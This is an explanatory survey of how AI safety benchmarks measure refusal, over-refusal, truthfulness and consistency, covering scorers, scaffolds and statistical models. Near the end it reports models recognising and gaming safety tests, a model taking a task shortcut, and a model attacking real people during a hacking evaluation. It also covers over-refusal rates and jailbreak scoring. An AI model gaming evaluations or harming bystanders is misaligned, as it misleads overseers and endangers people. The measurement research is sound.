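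Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the instructions that a company places before a user's messages. The models differed greatly in both d′ and c. Prompts that stressed refusing made all 13 models stricter than prompts that stressed answering did, and lowered average c from 0.55 to 0.30. After accounting for the other variables, the type of prompt explained 29% of the variance in c but only 8% of the variance in d′.

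Models therefore differ in judgement as well as strictness, and a company can change the strictness of its chatbot without improving its judgement much. The estimates for the three strongest models are rough because those models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, while the others answered 850. Many of the harmful requests came from HarmBench and all the harmless ones came from XSTest, so d′ for those ten models may partly reflect differences in style between the two benchmarks.

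Some apparent strictness comes from filters outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter caused almost three quarters of the over-refusals that a user would see.

### Three factors or three scorers

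*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* scored each of its eight benchmarks with the scorer that benchmark prescribed, so not all eight used the same one.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge, specially trained |
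| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language-model judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Avoiding misconceptions | Similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
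| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching |

The factors match differences in how the benchmarks are scored. Every benchmark on the strictness factor uses a language-model judge, both benchmarks on the contextual-harm factor use string matching, and the two on the truthfulness factor use neither. This is an inference from the table, not one of the researchers' findings. They named the factors after their content and did not test whether scoring methods could explain them.

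Randomly dividing the eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would have a 1 in 210 chance of matching the scorers this well. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because we noticed the match only after seeing the results, and it depends on treating a classifier and a similarity score as one kind of scorer. But content does not explain the groups well either, since the five tests of refusing harmful requests are spread over all three factors.

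Two tests scored by string matching could easily agree because of the scoring method. String matching looks for stock refusal phrases, so its results depend on how a model words its answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compares it with a judge over a large set of prompts. String matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but the judge put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational way, string matching gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%. The gap between the two models was 26 points with string matching and 9 with the judge. Any two benchmarks that use string matching will share errors of this kind, which could account for some of the 0.58 correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

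The scorer explanation is weaker for truthfulness, since a classifier and a similarity score share no obvious error. However, the similarity score is noisy. When the researchers collected answers from the same models again, a median of 25% of TruthfulQA scores changed, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Much of this noise should average out over 817 questions, but the rest may still make TruthfulQA look more separate from the other tests than it is.

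Judge error is least convincing as an explanation for the refusal strictness results. If judges favoured some models, those models would score higher on all four benchmarks, and OR-Bench-Hard would load in the same direction as the rest. It loads in the opposite direction, as we would expect if models really differ in how readily they refuse. A judge that mistook cautious answers for refusals could also produce opposite loadings, but it would have to make that mistake very often to produce correlations of around −0.7. Language-model judges can be more accurate than that. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, human evaluators agreed with the judge on 93% to 97% of safe-or-unsafe decisions.

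The main doubt is therefore whether contextual harm is separate from strictness. Rescoring the AdvBench answers with a language-model judge would help settle this. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench, the scorer would be the more likely explanation for their original separation.

### Studies that use the same scorer throughout

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by analysing a single benchmark, with the same two language models judging every answer. The paper considered four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety results, but models passed between 92% and 94% of the questions in three of them. Only the fourth, HarmBench, separated the 81 models. Its 398 usable questions consist of 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

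Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The best one-trait model gave the actual answers a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a model with a separate trait for each kind of request. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. HarmBench therefore measures more than one trait even when the scorer is held constant, although a one-trait model reproduces its overall ranking almost perfectly.

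Most of the difference comes from the copyright questions. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model prints a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them, not only on its willingness to refuse. Without the copyright questions, using separate traits for direct and contextual requests raised the typical probability only from about 75% to 76%. This improvement appeared in all five random splits, but it is so small that a single refusal trait remains a good approximation for those 298 questions.

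Copyright also complicated comparisons between developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their total HarmBench score, the two groups still differed on 13 questions. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, the groups differed on only one. Models with the same total had evidently scored differently on the three types of request. The researchers caution that the finer matching could also hide real differences between the developers, because it uses the same questions it is meant to check.

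*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* also used one judge throughout. On MultiJail, the set of requests behind its one-dimensional result, the largest eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second. On XSafety, a broader set, the ratio was 3.3, just above the researchers' threshold of 3. The broader content may have introduced a second trait, but the lower ratio could also come from noise, because the researchers collected ten answers to each MultiJail prompt and only one to each XSafety prompt. In their simulation of data with a single trait, the first component explained 73% of the variance with ten answers per prompt and 24% with one.

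The sample also made a single dimension more likely to emerge. Its 61 configurations came from far fewer models, because the researchers ran many models at several levels of randomness. Sixteen configurations were versions of Grok, which complied with up to 28% of the harmful requests, while no other model family exceeded 12%. The main dimension may therefore partly reflect the difference between Grok and the other models.

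### BenchMIRT and its reversed scale

For BenchMIRT, Ai2 fitted a multidimensional statistical model to the answers of 100 open language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten came from a safety suite. The fit did not use these categories, but it still produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 called general reasoning and safety. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

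The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety, as published |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The negative correlations with safety must mean that the safety scale runs backwards, so a model with a high value on it complies with more harmful requests. The correlations would also be negative if the benchmark scores counted successful attacks, but higher scores appear to mean safer behaviour. Ai2 describes ToxiGen, another test in the suite, as nearly saturated because models average 92%, and says that WMDP rewards a model for refusing or failing to give dangerous knowledge.

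The formula multiplies each trait by a question's discrimination, so reversing the sign of both does not change the model's predictions. The software can return either version, and researchers normally turn the scale round before naming it. Once reversed, the safety dimension correlates at 0.90 with HarmBench and 0.41 with MATH, so the safer models in this sample also tended to be somewhat better at mathematics.

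Scores on six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlate with the safety dimension at between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value. This is the strongest evidence so far that such tests measure something in common, but that could be strictness as easily as safety, because nearly all the questions in those tests reward refusing. WildJailbreak has only 250 harmless prompts among its 2,250. Ai2 found that performance on these correlated with general reasoning. If the safety dimension measured only strictness, models that refused more harmful prompts should have done worse on the harmless ones. But the harmless prompts may have been too easy to provoke many refusals from any model that understood them.

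Answer format may matter here too. BBQ and WMDP are multiple-choice safety tests, and scores on both follow reasoning much more closely than safety. Their content could also explain this, since BBQ requires careful reading and WMDP requires scientific knowledge. The analysis doesn't separate the effects of format and content.

All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not show the same two dimensions.

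### Why the number of factors depends on the tests

Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The difference can be large even when the models and their traits stay the same.

Suppose once more that refusal tests measure d + s and over-refusal tests measure d − s, with d and s unrelated. d has variance 1, s has variance 2, and each test has its own error with variance 1. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.75, and a refusal test correlates with an over-refusal test at −0.25. The table shows the two largest eigenvalues for three sets of six tests.

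| Tests in the set | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 refusal | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 refusal, 1 over-refusal | 4.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 refusal, 3 over-refusal | 3.25 | 1.75 |

With six refusal tests, a researcher would find one factor and might call it safety, but it mixes judgement and strictness. Adding one over-refusal test would still give one factor, because the second eigenvalue stays below 1. Only the balanced set shows that judgement and strictness are separate traits.

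The same reasoning helps explain why the real studies disagree. MultiJail consists almost entirely of harmful requests, and its researchers found one main dimension. Ai2 added six reasoning benchmarks and found a reasoning dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* includes no tests of mathematics or general knowledge, so a capability factor could appear only under another name. Its truthfulness factor may be a capability factor, since Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability. The paper also includes only one dedicated over-refusal test, which is not enough to separate judgement from strictness.

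None of these analyses includes a separate benchmark for prompt injection or for consistency under rewording. They can show that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others, but not whether those models also ignore injected instructions or answer consistently when a prompt is reworded.

### When more of a trait is worse

Standard item response models assume that more of a trait always raises a language model's chance of success on an item or, if the item's discrimination is negative, always lowers it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that this assumption suits capabilities but not propensities (tendencies to behave in particular ways), because a model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

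They give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. To represent this, their formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − bₗ)) × σ(a(bᵤ − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, bₗ and bᵤ are the lower and upper limits of the ideal band, the slope a sets how sharply success falls outside the band, and A makes the probability reach 1 in the middle. For the gamble, the limits on a scale of risk aversion are −3 and 1. With their standard adjustment for the width of the band and a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds 54% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds 4% of the time. Removing either limit gives the ordinary two-parameter model.

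A model must be strict enough to refuse HarmBench requests, which set only a lower limit on refusal strictness, and lenient enough to answer OR-Bench-Hard requests, which set only an upper limit. Ordinary factor analysis can handle both by giving OR-Bench-Hard a negative loading. But neither end of the resulting factor is safe, because a good model needs a level of strictness between the two limits.

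Some requests can be answered either too strictly or too permissively. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a refusal withholds a useful warning, while a detailed recipe for toxic gas goes too far. Success on this question therefore rises with strictness and then falls. An ordinary item response model could estimate the question's discrimination as near zero, so a researcher looking for informative questions might discard it.

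Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their method on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push 12 models towards either extreme. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured level correlated at 0.9 or more with the level requested in the prompt. Introversion was harder to shift, and for one model the correlation was only 0.12.

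The measurements also improved predictions of performance slightly. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding information about the tendency to overreach raised the average AUC by about 0.02 over a prediction based on the abilities each question requires. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding information about propensities raised the AUC by 0.019 when the test questions came from a benchmark left out of training, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. It made no clear difference when the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

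Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the list to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions written by a language model. Without seeing the intended limits, a second language model matched both exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. The researchers have not yet used the battery to measure an AI system, and they leave open whether propensities that are distinct in people, such as wanting power and valuing it, are distinct in models. The list does not include refusal strictness, and adding it would require judging the minimum and maximum acceptable strictness for each request.

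## Experiments that change the scorer, the question format or the surrounding software

A benchmark combines a set of questions, an answer format and a scorer, so when two benchmarks rank models differently, the correlation between their scores cannot show which of these caused the difference. Desai and colleagues had this problem because nearly all their refusal tests used a judge model and none of their capability tests did.

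An experimenter can change one part of an evaluation and keep the rest fixed. For example, if two scorers grade the same saved answers, any difference in the results must come from the scorers, because random variation in the model's answers is the same for both.

A scorer that takes the same number of points off every model doesn't change the correlations between tests. A method changes them only if it helps or hurts some models more than others, and it raises the correlation between two tests only if it favours the same models on both.

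### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks of harmful requests: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five base their categories of harm on the usage policies of major AI companies, so we might expect them to agree. The researchers collected one answer to every prompt from each of 13 open models, then ran all five scorers on every answer. This gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, five of which were the published benchmarks.

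The scorers set very different thresholds for calling an answer unsafe. HarmEval's scorer flags anything that raises an ethical concern, JailbreakBench's flags specific harmful details, and ForbiddenQuestions' flags almost any answer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer gave an unsafe rate of 97%. For the same answers, the rate was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI all use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the 16-point range among them comes from the judge's instructions and scale.

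The researchers then measured how much each model's unsafe rate varied when they changed either the scorer or the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, with a p-value of 0.05, and they call the result suggestive. Some of the variation across scorers must come from certain scorers being stricter with every model, which would not affect the models' rankings.

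The rankings changed less at the top and bottom than in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. A model tuned for finance moved up to nine places. Models in the middle of a ranking often have similar scores, though, so even a small effect from the scorer can reorder them.

### Agreement by type of harm

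The same paper applied Campbell and Fiske's approach, with types of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For each type of harm, the researchers calculated two average rank correlations. The first is between different benchmarks' rankings for that harm, and the second is between that harm and other harms on the same benchmark. A type of harm passes if the first correlation is higher.

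| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
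| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The top four categories pass and the next three fail, all by less than 0.03. With 13 independent models, even a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, so these margins are too small to justify treating fraud as valid and malware as invalid. In all seven categories, switching to another benchmark changes the ranking about as much as switching to another type of harm.

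The hate, political campaigning and privacy categories clearly fail. To find out why, the researchers read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. Some were requests for explanations, such as how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. One scorer may penalise any substantial explanation, while another penalises only step-by-step help. The researchers also matched categories by name, so the "privacy" prompts in two benchmarks may cover quite different things.

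The choice of models probably raised the correlations of around 0.8, which makes them weaker evidence of a general tendency to refuse. Three of the 13 models had been modified to stop refusing, which widened the range of scores. If two models always took the two least safe places and the other 11 were in random order on every test, the rank correlation between two tests would still average 0.39. If a third model also always came out safest, the average would be 0.54. The benchmarks' correlations for hate, political campaigning and privacy are all below 0.39, so on these harms the benchmarks may agree only on a few extreme models, or not even on those.

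A better test for a general tendency would correlate scores for different harms on different benchmarks, such as fraud on HEx-PHI and malware on StrongREJECT. If those correlations were also around 0.8, a shared scorer could not easily explain them. They could still reflect refusal strictness, because none of the five benchmarks measures over-refusal.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 questions, each asked once with answer options and once without. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers, averaged over the models.

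| Test | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

A program checked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scorer. A lenient judge could have raised the open scores on the three safety tests. Open answers scored lower on MMLU, so the judge would have to be more lenient on the safety tests than on MMLU. This is possible because it had separate instructions for each test.

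On MMLU, answer options let a model recognise an answer that it might not have produced unaided. Faulty questions also account for some of the multiple-choice advantage. Three of the 50 questions referred to options that the open version left out. When Gringras removed them from the results for models answering directly, the advantage fell from 8.8 points to 6.0.

The format affected some models more than others. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42% with options to 75% without them, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57% to 60%. GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open one. The two rankings of the five models still correlate at 0.8, and Llama 4 came last in both. The order therefore changed fairly little even though the average score changed by 20 points. However, five models are too few to estimate the correlation well.

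BBQ no longer separated the models once the answer options were removed. Their scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% with options but only from 97.5% to 100% without them. Each model gave 120 open answers, so the best and worst models differed by three answers. Scores this close would correlate weakly with scores on almost any other test.

### Software around the model

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times and passes text between the calls. In the main part of the study, Gringras compared direct answers with three scaffolds, using six models and 60,112 scored answers. The tests were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test, and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench in which three quarters of the requests were harmless.

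In the ReAct scaffold, a model can use simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into smaller ones, gives them to separate copies of the model, and combines their answers. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

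Question format also caused part of the drop for map-reduce. In the 150 runs Gringras inspected, half of the original inputs contained answer options, but almost none of the smaller questions did. On a subset of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Asking models to reason at length without dividing the question changed their scores by −0.4 to 5.5 points, so longer reasoning does not explain the drop.

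On sycophancy, the average for map-reduce was almost the same as for direct answers, but individual models changed a lot in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the best and worst of the five models shrank from 38 points to 16, and their rankings with and without map-reduce correlate at only 0.5.

In a further experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Telling models to check hard for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Models became too cautious, replying that the answer was unknown on 31.6% of questions where the passage contained it, up from 9.4%. Telling them to check hard for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by between 0.4 and 18.7 points.

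If some models were more robust than others in general, a model that changed little in one of these experiments should also change little in the other. Across the five models in both experiments, however, the sizes of the two changes have a rank correlation of −0.3. Opus 4.6 had the smallest loss on BBQ under the strict bias review but the largest change on sycophancy when the answer options were removed. GPT-5.2 had the smallest change on sycophancy and the second-largest loss on BBQ. Five models are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but the result does not support a general robustness factor.

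### How much of a score belongs to the model

Gringras also estimated how much of the variation in the 60,112 answers came from each part of the experiment. An interaction such as "model × benchmark" means the differences between models depend on the benchmark.

| Source of variation | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5 |
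| Model × scaffold | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 77.6 |

The last row is large because each answer is either safe or unsafe, and questions within a benchmark differ greatly. Gringras emphasises that the choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the scaffold. However, benchmark's 15.1% share mostly reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others, which does not in itself affect rankings. For example, when asked directly, models gave safe answers to 91% of the BBQ questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions.

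Differences between models that persist across the benchmarks (the model share, 1.5%) are slightly smaller than differences that appear only on particular benchmarks (the model × benchmark share, 1.9%). This is the important comparison for judging whether there is a general trait.

Generalizability theory uses such estimates to calculate how far we can trust an average score. Suppose we average each model's results over n_b benchmarks and n_s scaffolds, and want to know whether the models would rank the same on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. The generalizability coefficient is

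G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ/n_s + σ²ₘ_b/n_b + σ²ₘₛ_b/(n_s n_b))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' true averages, σ²ₘₛ is the variance of the interaction between model and scaffold, and σ²ₘ_b is the variance of the interaction between model and benchmark. The last term, σ²ₘₛ_b, combines the variance of the three-way interaction with any remaining error. Benchmark difficulty does not appear in the formula because it affects every model equally. G runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the models' averages on two different random sets of benchmarks and scaffolds.

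For the five models with complete data, G was 0.251. The estimated variance of the true averages was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. A G of 0.251 therefore implies a total error variance of about 0.0021, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. This means the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds more variation to the averages than real differences between models do. Most of the error comes from the benchmarks, so adding benchmarks would raise G. Gringras projects that G would reach 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

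The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. To see what this means for a general trait, we can convert G into the average correlation r between two benchmarks. If we ignore the smaller effects of scaffolds and assume that scores vary equally on every benchmark,

r = G / (n_b − (n_b − 1)G)

With four benchmarks, a G of 0.251 implies an average correlation of about 0.08. At the ends of the interval, the average correlation would be 0 and 0.64, so the data are compatible with anything from four unrelated benchmarks to four that share a strong general factor.

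The interval is so wide that, as Gringras concludes, nobody should approve or reject a model based on this average safety score, though that does not show that such averages are useless. The estimate also depends heavily on small choices about which data to include. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and falls to 0 on the data before exclusions, which still included sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Gemini. None of the four benchmarks tests jailbreaks or prompt injection, so even a precise result would be little evidence for or against a factor common to all kinds of robustness.

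### Keywords, classifiers and judges

Many earlier studies of refusal searched answers for stock phrases. Gringras compared this keyword scoring with a judge model on 11,622 answers to XSTest and OR-Bench. Cohen's kappa between the two methods was only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword scoring would have made four of five exploratory findings about scaffolds wrong or exaggerated. In one set of intermediate answers, it flagged 39.3% as containing harmful information, while the judge flagged only 4.4%.

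Even multiple-choice results depend on the scorer. While testing commercial scaffolds, Gringras found that the scoring program was treating the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as an answer choice. Correcting the error reduced the gap between two scaffolds on a test of facts about AI from 48 points to 15.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three models with 50 harmful requests. One kind succeeded 96.0% of the time according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a judge model. It ranked first of the eight with the keywords and classifier, and last with the judge. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only restated the request in English, which gives no help but also contains no refusal phrase.

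No scorer was always the strictest. One jailbreak never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the judge. The choice of scorer therefore matters a great deal when researchers compare attacks. It made less difference to comparisons of models' average results over the eight jailbreaks.

| Model | Keyword matching (%) | Classifier (%) | Judge model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
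| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74 | 18 | 23 |
| Vicuna 7B | 87 | 28 | 47 |

Llama 2 resisted attacks best and Vicuna worst with every scorer, even though the success rates differed enormously between scorers. A scorer that badly misjudges attacks therefore does not necessarily rank models badly. However, these three models differ greatly in resistance, and the order of more closely matched models could well change with the scorer.

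Judge models make serious mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels of models' responses to harmful requests and attacks. On a set with as many harmful as harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Earlier reports that judges agree with people more than 90% of the time used different samples, so they don't necessarily contradict this result. Here, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. The sample therefore leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and consists mostly of responses that one judge had misclassified. Judges that do well on an ordinary set of harmful requests may still do badly on the unusual text that attacks produce.

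A judge's false alarms inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack gets many attempts, because benchmarks usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any one response. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 90 harmless responses about 60% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

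Scoring errors that vary with the model being tested are the most likely to distort a factor analysis. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, compared with 58% for a larger Gemma model.

Using several judges only partly solves the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Each judge also did much worse than usual on responses that the other three had misjudged. Two benchmarks with different judges may therefore still share a method effect.

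Scorers can also mix capability into a safety score. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* tested 26 small models with scorers that give 1 for a safe response, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything unclear. Longer and less fluent responses were more likely to receive 0.5. A model that refuses half of all harmful requests and complies with the rest would score 0.5, and so would a model that always produces nonsense. Counting unclear responses as safe would raise the second model's score to 1, and counting them as harmful would lower it to 0. The researchers found that choices like this changed the rankings substantially, although the responses were the same.

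### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If this improves some models' behaviour more than others', those models will score higher on many tests. The tests could then appear to measure a shared safety trait, even if those models behave no better in ordinary use. Changing the scorer would not reveal the problem, because the test changes the behaviour being scored.

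Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. A study that combines older and newer models could therefore find a factor that partly reflects when each model came out.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test influenced a choice. cheema (*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026) notes that the company found such signs in 43% of test transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Nobody can adjust a safety score for test recognition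 without that information.

If every model recognised every test, recognition itself could not make their scores correlate, but differences in how they respond to it could. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment which suggests that these differences can be large. Peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. This doubled the gap between the models from 23 to 46 percentage points. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

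Believing that a situation is a test can also accompany worse behaviour. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so believing the targets were simulated cannot fully explain the attacks.

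Models that recognize they are being tested could therefore score higher on tests of refusal and lower on tests in which they act in a simulated world. This would weaken the correlation between the two kinds of test, or even make it negative, and hide a trait that both measure. To measure the effect, researchers could run several safety tests on many models, with and without strong signs that they are being tested, and compare the correlations between tests in the two conditions.

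## Consistency when a question is reworded

A typo, an extra line break or a synonym rarely changes a question's meaning, but it can change a language model's answer. If models differ in a general tendency to stay consistent, those that are more consistent when typos are added should also be more consistent when questions are paraphrased or reformatted, across tasks. This should also hold among models of equal accuracy, since otherwise the general capability factor could explain the pattern.

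### The case that consistency follows accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model becomes consistent on a task once it has mastered that task. They think consistency is not mainly a property of the model itself, so there is no need to assume a general tendency to be consistent.

They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. From easiest to hardest, these were IMDB (judging whether film reviews are positive), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), MMLU, RewardBench (judging which of two answers is better), MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They asked every question in 24 ways, combining two wordings of the instructions, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three levels of noise (none, a different character in place of each space, or a random string at each end of the prompt).

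A question counts as consistent only if all 24 answers match, whether they are right or wrong. If cᵢ is 1 when question i passes and 0 when it fails, then for N questions

consistency = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On average, consistency rose by 1.05 points for each point of accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency will improve as models master more tasks, so researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring it separately. They limit this conclusion to mild changes that preserve meaning, and leave open whether it applies to attacks.

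### Why the correlation is so high

Accuracy and consistency partly measure the same thing, since a model that is always right must also be consistent. Suppose that on four-option questions, models always answer correctly when they know the answer and otherwise guess afresh for each version. A model that knows 40% of the answers will have 55% accuracy and about 40% consistency, while one that knows 80% will have 85% accuracy and about 80% consistency. Accuracy would then predict consistency almost perfectly, and measuring consistency would add no new information about the models.

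To show that the link is more than arithmetic, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the models with a random baseline. If a model's accuracy is p and its errors are independent, it will answer all 24 versions correctly with probability p²⁴. For an accuracy of 92%, the average on BoolQ, that probability is only 14%. The models exceeded their baselines on BoolQ by an average of 62.9 points.

But errors are not independent, because some questions are harder for a model than others. A model that always gave the same wrong answers to the same 8% of questions would have 92% accuracy and 100% consistency. Consistency above the baseline therefore shows that errors are concentrated on particular questions, which would be true of almost any model.

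Pooling easy and hard datasets also makes differences between models look small. Suppose two models both have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30% on three datasets. The first model's consistency is also 90%, 60% and 30%, and the second's is 10 points lower on each dataset. Accuracy then explains 96% of the variance in consistency, even though the first model is always more consistent. In the real data, accuracy also varied widely between datasets, averaging 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA. The published scores imply that differences between datasets account for about 87% of the variance in accuracy.

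Models with similar accuracy on the same dataset could differ widely in consistency. On IMDB, all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate, but their consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, the accuracies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, the standard error of that 22-point gap is about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger model was also far more consistent on MMLU, where it was only 6 points more accurate.

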